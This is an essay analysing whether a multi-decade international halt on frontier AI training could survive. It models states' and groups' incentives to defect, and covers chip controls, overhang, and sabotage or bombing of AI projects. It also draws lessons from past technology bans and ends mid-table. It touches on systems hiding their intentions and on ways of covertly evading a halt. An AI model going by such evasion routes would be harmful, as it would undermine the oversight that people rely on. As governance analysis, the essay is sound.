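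Brain emulation has the same problem. Its researchers use machine learning to trace nerve cells through millions of microscope images, which the draft should allow as a specific application. Turning the resulting map into a working brain is legally harder, because whatever researchers discover about how brains learn could also help someone build AI. The draft provides secure channels for reporting such accidental discoveries. Emulation laboratories would need these channels, and probably also resident auditors and limits on what they could publish. These measures would slow the work that the halt is meant to allow time for.

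Some researchers would move to countries outside the halt. If 4% of the 5,000 technical staff at the top companies did so, that would be 200 people, about as many as the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists as authors. Scher and colleagues cite the United States' recruitment of German rocket engineers after the Second World War as a precedent for governments paying experts well to serve the state's interests, but a government outside the agreement could make the same offer. The draft would deny such a country AI chips, which would limit what the newcomers could do at first. Members could also stop researchers from emigrating, but then people who had broken no law would lose the right to leave their own country, perhaps for the rest of their careers.

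## Why states and groups would break the halt or keep it

Whether a government outside the halt would hire those researchers, or a member would secretly employ its own, depends on what it expects to gain and lose. An actor has a reason to defect when

p × G > C + P + H

A state or group deciding whether to break the halt weighs the gain it expects from a finished system, and the chance of finishing before anyone stops it, against the cost of the training run, the punishment it expects, and the harm its own system might do to it. The expected punishment is lower if the actor thinks it could escape it. Each actor relies on its own estimates, so a government that wrongly thinks the danger is exaggerated may still defect.

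| Term | Likely change over thirty years | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of finishing | Rises | Smaller runs need fewer chips and people |
| G, gain | Probably rises | Ideas pile up, so a single run achieves more |
| C, cost of the run | Falls | Better algorithms, and cheaper chips unless governments freeze them |
| P, expected punishment | Falls for small groups, uncertain for states | Small sites are harder to find, and institutions may strengthen or decay |
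| H, feared harm | Uncertain | Safety research and fading memories lower it, a serious accident would raise it |

### The powers that run the halt

The United States and China could afford an illicit training run from the first day of the halt, so cost hardly affects whether they keep it. Their decision depends mostly on how much they fear the technology and each other.

The 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that whether a country gains by racing to build superintelligence can depend on whether its rival races. Its author, Joe Carlsmith, works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A government that expects its rival to rush should therefore rush too. But if the rival holds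 back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may well outweigh the benefits of winning. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation is stable as long as each side expects it of the other. Carlsmith disputes the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

The government's goals determine how much suspicion such a halt could survive. Suppose it values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, a shared world at 75 and extinction at 0, and that each country is equally likely to finish first if both rush. With Carlsmith's risks, staying in the halt is worth 67.5 if the rival is honest and 20 if it is cheating. Rushing is worth 50 if the rival is honest and 35 if it is cheating. Under these assumptions, the government should stay in unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above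 54%. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs.

| Extinction risk if it builds first, if its rival does, if neither rushes | Value of a rival-led world | Chance of cheating above which it should rush |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 60%, 10% | 50 | 54% |
| 35%, 45%, 10% | 50 | 12% |
| 20%, 30%, 10% | 50 | It should rush anyway |
| 50%, 60%, 10% | 0 (shared world 50) | It should rush anyway |

If the risk people fear from AI falls modestly, the halt becomes much more fragile. Progress in alignment research could therefore tempt governments to break the halt well before that progress justified ending it.

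The last row describes leaders who think defeat is as bad as extinction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

A government that doubted it could win decisively would have less reason to rush. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that theft and sabotage would make a decisive lead hard to achieve. Its final table gives each country 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. With exactly these numbers, though, a country that suspects its rival even slightly does better by racing, because it still gets 3 points if the rival holds back and gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival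 races. The paper adds that extinction may be worse than the table allows, and that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the risk of a disaster, however large, does not slow a race already under way if the disaster would hurt both countries equally, whoever caused it. Each country then faces the same loss whether it deploys its system or waits, so the loss does not affect its decision. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins, in which restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first.

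A working halt is closer to the second model, because the disaster does not happen if both sides hold back. Once each side believes the other is secretly building AI, they are in the race Tan describes. Tan suggests making the winner share the prize, so that coming first matters less. That might help with a planned end to the halt, but a country that had broken a treaty to win would have little reason to share.

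Research on algorithms is the most likely source of suspicion. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could verify limits on chips well enough for at least a few years, but that neither side could be sure the other had no secret research programme. Each might then run one of its own, even if both would rather stop. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If algorithms improved only 1.2-fold a year, catching up would take about 13 and 25 years respectively. A government that could predict when a rival would catch up would have a reason to break the halt first.

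### States outside the halt

A state that never joined the halt can weaken it without breaking a promise or building superintelligence. MIRI points out that such a state could host research that members have banned and sell AI services more cheaply than supervised companies can. Members would also have to pay to monitor it. The greatest danger is that if it raced to build superintelligence and members doubted they could stop it, those with their own chips might leave the halt and race too.

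Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would offer non-members access to its computing clusters for approved uses, technical support, and help with monitoring costs. Countries that still refused to join would face the draft's chip controls and a ban on imports of their AI services. Most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States or China, so these measures should persuade most of them. A state already under heavy sanctions, such as North Korea, has much less to lose.

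Denying such a state chips would work for a long time but perhaps not for thirty years. MIRI expects that a state with little computing power would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. Ten thousand H100s, which cost about $310 million at the draft's price, can do 3 × 10^25 operations in three months at 40% of their rated speed. If a state kept them working and algorithms improved 1.2-fold a year, a three-month run twenty years later could do what takes 1.2 × 10^27 operations today, more than twice Grok 4's training run. A freeze on chip production would not prevent this, because the state would already have the chips.

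### Private groups

A company could not openly sell a forbidden model, so a halt removes most of the ordinary profit from training one. Some groups would still have criminal or ideological motives, or believe that superintelligence would be good for everyone. Carlsmith notes that an actor who does not believe in the danger may press ahead whatever anyone else does. Assuring such a group that its rivals have stopped would not help. If thousands of groups could train a forbidden model, the one that did would probably be badly underestimating the danger, so caution among most researchers offers little protection.

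A hardware freeze makes the most difference here. Suppose a group expects to gain $1 billion if it finishes, has a 5% chance of finishing and fears no harm from its own system. Its expected gain is $50 million. If its members value avoiding the expected punishment at $30 million, they would go ahead only if the run cost less than $20 million. After twenty years in which algorithms improve 1.2-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $26 million with chip prices frozen, and the group would stay out. If chips had kept improving at the recent rate, the run would cost about $9,000 and the group would go ahead. A richer or more fanatical group would go ahead in both cases.

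Long prison sentences may not deter a group that expects a finished superintelligence to make it impossible to punish. Such a group would fear punishment only if its project failed, so a high chance of early discovery matters more than the length of the sentence.

### What piles up during a halt

Overhang increases what a defector could gain and shortens the breakout time. Today a government with 5 million H100-equivalents would need about nine months for a training run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's. If it still had that many working chips after twenty years, and algorithms had improved 1.2-fold a year, it could reach the same result in about a week.

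AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens when developers resume after a pause. In one, they quickly catch up to where they would have been without it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so the pause delays everything that follows. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two. A developer learns from each training run how to do a larger one, so a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment, talent and data that speed further progress, and a halt would cut these off. New methods might also fail when first tried at full size.

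These are good reasons to doubt that a defector would catch up fully, but it may not need to. If twenty years of research produced only five years' worth of usable progress, that could still take the defector past a dangerous level. Even if the government in the example needed ten attempts, it could finish within about ten weeks.

The size of the overhang matters only if someone evades the rules or the rules end suddenly. According to AI Impacts, a limit on training could end overnight if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's success repealed it. A hardware freeze would shrink the part of the overhang that comes from better chips, but only restrictions on research would stop new ideas from adding to it.

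### Sanctions, sabotage and force

The MIRI draft relies on force as a last resort. It allows members to take "protective actions" against any state or group when there is credible evidence that it is building superintelligence or about to start. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. The draft would require the attacker to name its targets publicly and say what would end the attack. The attacker could not use the attack to take territory or change a regime, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

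These rules are hard to reconcile with the veto the United States and China hold over inspections, because a protective action needs no advance approval, only a review afterwards. If China kept inspectors out of a suspected site, the United States could cite its own intelligence reports and claim a legal right to bomb it. The dispute procedure gives an accused state five days to explain itself, by which time most of a one-week breakout would be over.

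Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think deterrence would arise without a treaty. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would disable the project, and since everyone would expect this, nobody could count on finishing. They describe the steps a state could take:

1. Spy on the project.
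2. Sabotage it covertly, for instance by corrupting the training run.
3. Attack its data centres or power supply openly by computer.
4. Bomb them.
5. Threaten targets unrelated to AI.

To keep such threats effective, states would agree not to fortify their data centres. They would also build them far from cities and let others check which projects are harmless.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would ban. They expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. But Carlsmith considers a standoff based on sabotage dangerously unstable, partly because it fails if countries develop good defences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that countries would also need to see clearly into each other's AI infrastructure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves write that the standoff is "not meant to persist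 for decades".

### Whether the threats would stay credible

A threat to bomb a gigawatt data centre is believable because other states can find it and destroying it would stop the project. But 320 chips could finish a training run at the draft's limit in three months, and they might be in a city warehouse. A government should attack only if the chance that it has the right building, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, exceeds the harm the attack would cause, including any retaliation. Smaller sites lower that chance without reducing the harm of bombing a foreign city.

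Other states would have to deter small groups through the government of the country where they live, and could impose sanctions until its police searched the building used for training. This should work where the government controls its territory and wants to keep its trade, but even a cooperative government might not know where to look. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not rely on deterring terrorists because they are less predictable than states. They would instead keep chips out of terrorists' hands, which gets harder as algorithms improve.

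Bombing the United States or China for breaking the halt would risk nuclear war, so the most credible punishment for either is that the other would start building AI too. That threat deters a government only as long as its fear of a race outweighs its expectation of winning.

Threats must also stay credible after the leaders who made them leave office. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds a significant gap in American strategy even for simpler cases, such as deterring foreign governments from stealing model weights or attacking American AI infrastructure. It calls for credible commitments to specific responses. A president who took office twenty years into a halt might be unwilling to risk war over a technology that had caused no visible harm in that time, and a rival might test the threat on the mere suspicion of this.

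Governments could make some punishments automatic so that enforcement depends less on a leader's resolve. Scher and colleagues suggest off-switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. A new leader could then punish a defector simply by not renewing. Carlsmith suggests building approved data centres where other countries could easily destroy them. These measures work only on declared chips, so they would help against open withdrawal but not against a hidden project.

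### How a pause could become permanent

Some critics fear instead that governments would keep a halt long after it had stopped being useful. In 2023 Matthew Barnett put the chance at 10% to 50% that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date. Governments might pass an indefinite ban from the start, keep extending a temporary one, or set safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them. If developers had to prove that a system was not hiding its intentions, they might fail for decades. Overhang would make the ban harder to lift, because each year of delay would increase the jump in AI ability that officials feared would follow.

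Matthew Barnett argues that such a ban would deprive humanity of enormous wealth and medical progress. He also doubts that governments could sustain it for more than a few decades without something like a global police state, because any country that broke it could become immensely rich.

Political support for a halt could well grow over time. The inspectorate would employ thousands of people whose careers depended on the halt. Officials would have reason to keep it, because people would blame them if they lifted it and caused a disaster, but not if keeping it prevented researchers from finding cures. People whose jobs AI threatened would also want to keep it, as would companies that made money from existing models and feared better ones. AI developers, the strongest lobby against the halt, would shrink in number. After twenty years, most engineers would never have trained a frontier model,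 and many voters would regard the halt as normal.

All this would make it harder for a government to withdraw openly or relax the rules, and the halt could become nearly impossible to repeal. It would do much less to discourage a secret military project, and almost nothing to stop a private group that already ignored the law, so the halt could still get easier to evade.

### When waiting stops being worth it

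A government might also leave because it decided that further delay did more harm than good. Carlsmith weighs the harms and benefits of each extra year. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, an average risk of 0.75%. Carlsmith adds a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Suppose safe superintelligence would remove both risks. Another year's delay would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares most about humanity's long-term future, or about 1 point for someone who cares most about the lives of people alive today.

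Carlsmith thinks alignment research could easily meet this standard for some years, though maybe not for decades. Nick Bostrom, considering only people alive today, concluded in 2026 that a pause of a few years at most would generally be in their interest. Over thirty years, other existential risks would add up to about 3%, and roughly a fifth of today's population would die at the average death rate Carlsmith uses. A halt that long would be worth it by either measure if it removed a 50% risk of extinction, but if it removed only a 5% risk, it would be worth it only to people who give great weight to future generations.

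Carlsmith worries most that enforcing a halt could concentrate power, but also that it could make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states. Ending a halt would be a problem too, because a country might have to reveal its methods to inspectors from rival countries to show that a new system was safe, and those rivals could then copy the methods in secret projects. A domestic regulator can keep a company's secrets, but the United States and China have no equally neutral body to do the same for them.

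If governments weigh the drawbacks this way, a halt that waits for brain emulation is harder to sustain. Alignment research may lower the risk a little every year, but a half-finished emulation hardly lowers it. For most of the thirty years, governments would put up with the delay without seeing much benefit. Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation and thinks a massive increase in effort could make a major difference. Clear milestones, such as a working emulation of a mouse, would also give a government tempted to leave in the fifteenth year some evidence that the wait would end.

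## Long-lived bans on technologies and what ended them

Some bans have already lasted as long as a wait for brain emulation might, so their history can help check theories about who would break a halt and why. The table lists eight well-documented bans on things that people could already do or would soon be able to do. They cover the main ways a ban can fail: cheaper methods, secret violation, withdrawal, and a change in technology or opinion. One of them, the pause on recombinant DNA, lasted only seven months, but people often cite it as a model for AI. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so the share that survived is weak evidence about a new ban's chances.

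| Ban | Start | End or present state | Means of checking | What broke or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | 1607 | Faded in the 1850s and 1860s | Licensed gunsmiths, village gun registers | Foreign warships |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1970 | In force, 191 members | IAEA inspections | Cheaper enrichment, black-market sales, one withdrawal |
| Supersonic flight over the United States | 1973 | Repeal proposed in June 2026 | Flight tracking, and people hear the boom | Quieter ways to fly |
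| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Replaced by safety rules in February 1975 | Researchers' own word | Agreement on safer methods |
| Biological weapons | 1975 | In force | None | Secret Soviet programme |
| Commercial whaling | 1986 | In force, but Japan left in 2019 | Governments' catch reports | Exemption for research, then withdrawal |
| CFC gases | 1987 treaty, production due to end worldwide by 2010 | In force | Governments' reports, independent air measurements | Illegal production |
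| Editing the genes of future children | National rules, from the 1990s | In force in most countries with rules | Ethics committees, clinic licences | One scientist and a few colleagues |

Many secret breaches are missing from the historical record because nobody discovered them. Between 1948 and the 1970s, Soviet whaling fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported, while their government sat on the commission that set the catch limits. Outsiders learned the scale only in the 1990s, when Russian scientists released the real figures.

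People also forget bans that work. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Few people would think of this as a technology ban. Grace also notes that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, although it might make them more competitive and they haven't explicitly coordinated to avoid it.

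Bans look more reliable than they are because some breaches are missing from the record. Some bans are missing too, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. The missing breaches matter more for an AI halt, because one successful secret breach could be enough to defeat it.

### Nuclear weapons and the gas centrifuge

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them while pursuing disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states that have explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched one and ten acquired weapons. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads, which leaves nine nuclear states today.

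Many experts expected far more countries to build nuclear weapons. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA judged that ten other countries had both the potential and the incentive to follow. According to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so.

The number stayed low even though enriching uranium, one of the hardest steps, became much cheaper. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion in a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Gas centrifuges, which separate heavier from lighter uranium by spinning it as a gas, later made such plants unnecessary. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp as saying that by the 1960s a handful of engineers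 and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

Centrifuge plants are also much harder to find than diffusion plants. Wood, Glaser and Kemp report in *Physics Today* (2008) that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a restaurant, while a diffusion plant uses 10,000. It looks like any other industrial building and leaks so little gas that the leak can't be detected from more than a few kilometres away. Forbidden AI training could become harder to find in the same way, if it moves from gigawatt data centres to racks that use no more power than a workshop.

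More than fifty years ago, the American contractor Union Carbide warned in a secret report, since published by the National Security Archive, that building a small clandestine centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult". Centrifuges spread anyway, partly because they are also the cheapest way to make fuel for power stations.

The price of the smallest useful enrichment plant still fell more slowly than the price of AI training might. The Oak Ridge plant cost about $500 million, or $6.6 billion in 2014 money. A drop from that to $20 million over 69 years is a 330-fold fall, or about 1.09-fold a year. This exaggerates the change, because Oak Ridge could make far more than one bomb's worth of uranium a year. If algorithms improved 1.2-fold a year and chips stopped improving, the cost of training a given AI model would fall 330-fold in 32 years. If chips also kept improving at the recent rate,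 it would take ten years.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He copied its centrifuge designs, took them home and built the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. He then turned his network of foreign suppliers into an export business.

Khan's early stock was surplus. When Pakistan moved to a centrifuge that could spin twice as fast, he was left with extra parts for the old model (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). AI chips left idle by a halt could supply a similar trade.

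In 1987 Iranian officials met Khan's network in a Dubai hotel room and paid about $3 million for a set of designs, according to openDemocracy. Iran struggled to build anything from them and began buying machines and parts in 1993. North Korea and Libya became customers too. Iraq turned Khan down because it feared a trap.

Libya placed the Khan network's largest order, for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) explains that this meant buying or making about a million parts, many of which came from a factory in Malaysia. On 4 October 2003, American and Italian authorities stopped the ship *BBC China* in the port of Taranto and removed five containers of centrifuge components. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Yourish and D'Souza's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* describes how Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and Pakistan's president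 pardoned him soon afterwards.

Khan had been selling for sixteen years by then, although Western intelligence services had followed him and eventually had informants inside the network. How much he helped his customers is less clear. RUSI notes that much of Libya's equipment barely left its packing crates, and that Khan had to replace some goods because their quality was so poor. His buyers could get machines more easily than the experience needed to run them. Buyers of smuggled AI chips would have less trouble, because AI depends less on such experience.

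### Why cheap centrifuges did not produce many more bombs

Nuclear weapons projects have become slower and less successful since enrichment got easier. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared the 17 projects that a country's leaders had firmly committed to. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and those took about seventeen years.

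Hymans blames the slowdown on bad management. Most of the later nuclear weapons projects were in countries whose rulers could easily overrule their scientists, and did so. The countries that failed were on average richer per person when they started than those that succeeded, so money was not the main obstacle. Iraq spent about $1 billion over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Hymans gives the NPT only modest credit for the slowdown, because its inspections were weak until the early 1990s.

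Kemp gives more weight to motives. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that the technical barrier had disappeared by the end of the 1980s. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that most countries able to build a bomb, such as Italy and Sweden, chose not to because they valued their economic and security ties more, and that some also accepted the norm against nuclear weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that governments should therefore focus on why states want weapons rather than on controlling the technology.

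The two explanations are compatible. If alliances and the NPT persuaded well-run countries not to seek nuclear weapons, the countries that did seek them would tend to be badly run. The treaty would then matter more than Hymans allows, because its main effect would be on states that never started a weapons project.

Security guarantees and bad management, two explanations for the limited spread of nuclear weapons, would apply less to an AI halt. The United States could ask its allies to do without nuclear weapons because it promised to protect them with its own. During a halt, nobody would have a superintelligence with which to make a similar promise. Bad management by a dictator might ruin a large state project, but a group with a few hundred chips does not need a large bureaucracy that could be mismanaged in this way.

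The NPT, the most successful arms control treaty, is also under strain. North Korea left in 2003 under a clause that requires only three months' notice, and tested its first bomb in 2006. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. The final dispute was over Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Members are still legally bound by the treaty, but its enforcement has come to depend partly on bombing.

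### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans the development and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The MIRI draft would have a similar weakness if the United States and China could block inspections of their own sites.

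The Soviet government helped write the convention and joined it, but expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that also did civilian medical research. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later defected, said it employed more than 30,000 people.

The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. An American and Russian team settled the question only in 1994, by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

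Western governments learned how large the programme was in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation and ordered the work to stop. The American government still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

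The Soviet Union kept the scale of its biological weapons programme secret for more than fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, even though the programme had over twenty times as many staff as Google's Gemini paper lists as contributors. This weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers to expose secret AI projects. The Soviet Union controlled travel and speech far more tightly than most countries do today, so a secret project in a democracy would probably leak sooner, but a moratorium has to work in closed countries too.

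The programme also shows that a state may cheat even when it has other powerful weapons. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Some of its officials seem to have doubted that the United States had ended its own biological programme in 1969, and without inspections nobody could prove to them that it had.

### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam and that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries had to stop producing it by 2010. Governments report their own production, but scientists can also measure the gas in the air. They used those measurements to expose a large violation:

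1. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues, mostly at American government laboratories, reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, probably from somewhere in eastern Asia.
2. Within two months the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam.
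3. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues studied readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, which showed peaks when the wind blew from eastern China. They traced 40% to 60% of the worldwide increase to that region, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.
4. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal production. By 2019, worldwide emissions had returned to roughly their level before the increase.

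The violation took about six years to discover and one or two more to stop. Scientists have never identified where the rest of the increase came from, partly because many regions have no monitoring station nearby. The treaty could survive the delay because a few years of extra emissions set back the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly.

Forbidden training releases nothing like CFC-11 that outsiders could measure in the air. The nearest equivalent to a rising level of CFC-11 would be the appearance of AI systems more capable than any legal model, and by then the ban would already have been broken.

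### Japan and commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Members did not present the ban as permanent, and agreed to assess whale stocks by 1990 and then consider new catch limits.

Japan lodged a formal objection to the International Whaling Commission's 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, which exempted it under the commission's rules. The United States threatened to cut Japan's fishing quota in American waters, and Japan withdrew the objection. But the American government was also reserving those waters for its own fleet. By 1988 Japan had lost its quota anyway, which left the United States without its main threat. The threat of export controls on AI chips could lose its force in the same way if the exporting country were already withholding the chips for other reasons.

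Japan stopped commercial whaling but kept killing hundreds of whales a year under an exemption for scientific research, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. Meanwhile, the International Whaling Commission's scientists had developed a cautious method for setting catch limits, but many members had come to oppose whaling on principle and would not vote to resume it. In September 2018 the commission rejected Japan's last proposal by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and restarted commercial whaling the next day.

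Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission did less damage than its opponents had feared. Japan gave up hunting in the Antarctic and now catches a few hundred whales a year in its own waters. Few Japanese people still want the meat. The country ate more than 200,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s but only a few thousand by the time it left. Governments are unlikely to lose interest in superintelligence in the same way.

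An AI halt could face the same dispute over how it should end. A government might join expecting the halt to last only until brain emulation worked, then find that other members had new reasons to continue. Precise conditions for lifting the ban would help, but the whaling moratorium had a fairly precise condition, and members could still override it by vote.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Outside pressure also ended the oldest restriction in the table, Japan's limits on guns. The standard account is Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them on a huge scale. From 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns, the country's military rulers, brought gunmaking under central control and allowed few orders. The samurai returned to the sword for more than two hundred years, until American warships arrived in 1853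 and Japan had to rearm.

Historians have raised serious doubts about the claim that Japan gave up guns, which would be the best example of a society giving up a decisive weapon if it were accurate. Tokugawa Japan never had a general ban. David Howell and others have shown that peasants owned many guns, which officials registered and farmers used to protect their crops from wild animals. Regional lords also kept arsenals. Gunmakers lost business mainly because Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the nineteenth century.

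The case therefore shows only that a government with no serious enemies can let its weapons fall behind until a stronger foreign power arrives. A worldwide halt would be meant to ensure that no such outsider existed, but one well-equipped state that refused to join could pose the same threat as the American warships did.

### The American ban on supersonic flight

The United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land since 1973 because of the loud boom they make. The ban lasted partly because people on the ground would hear any violation. It also affected few companies, and passengers could take slower planes instead.

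The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that regulators objected to the noise of supersonic flight, not the speed. In 1973 researchers could not identify an acceptable noise level, so the agency banned all flight faster than sound. It expected that aircraft might one day fly that fast without a boom reaching the ground, and allowed test flights so that manufacturers could try to show this.

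President Trump ordered the repeal of the US ban on supersonic flight over land in June 2025. A year later the FAA proposed replacing the speed limit with a noise limit that would allow a sonic boom to raise air pressure on the ground by at most 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was almost twenty times stronger. Public comments closed on 17 August 2026, and the rule was still pending eight days later (DLA Piper, 2026). Congress was also considering a bill on supersonic flight, and the president's order sets a deadline of June 2027 for final noise standards, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

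The 1973 rule used speed as a proxy for noise, much as an AI halt uses training compute as a proxy for danger. Both measures are easy to check but become less accurate as technology improves. Better aircraft made the speed limit stricter than necessary, so keeping it unchanged did no harm beyond some inconvenience. A fixed compute limit instead becomes too loose as training methods improve.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

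In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer genes. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with safety rules. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits, and the rest could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk.

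Nobody is known to have broken the pause. It was short and affected a small field whose members knew one another and mostly depended on the same few funders. They also had a practical alternative, which was to do the work in weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar rules into detailed guidelines, which it relaxed from the late 1970s as years of experiments produced no disaster.

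Competing researchers soon broke even these milder rules. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet approved. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

After their pause, biologists could relax their safety rules and return to normal work because they could test the feared harm on a small scale. Any supporters of an AI halt who hope to follow the same path would find comparable evidence about superintelligence much harder to get.

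### Gene-edited babies

Many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, because the child could pass the changes to later generations. These bans were easy to keep while editing was difficult. In 2012 scientists introduced CRISPR, a cheap and fairly simple editing tool, and thousands of laboratories soon had it.

The first known breach came six years later, in November 2018, when the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003 but set no clear punishment. According to the Chinese authorities, his team had forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none raised a public alarm.

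Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. A third edited child had been born by then. China later made such work a crime, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. In 2025, though, an American company raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be safe.

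Stigma seems to have deterred imitators, but it did not stop He Jiankui, who expected editing embryos to make him famous. CRISPR had put the banned procedure within reach of thousands of teams, and the one that went ahead was unusually confident about the risks. A halt on AI might fail in the same way once training is cheap. The world found out about He Jiankui's work quickly because he wanted it to, whereas someone secretly training a superintelligence would have less reason to publicize it.

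### What separates lasting bans from failed ones

Five features explain much of the difference. The table gives rough judgements for six of the bans and for an AI halt.

| Ban | Military value | Substitute | Visibility of a breach | Who could break it | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | An ally's protection | High for a test, low for a centrifuge plant | Dozens of states | Strong |
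| Biological weapons | Disputed | Other weapons | Very low | Most states, some groups | Very strong |
| CFCs | None | Slightly dearer chemicals | High, but only after years | Many small factories | Moderate |
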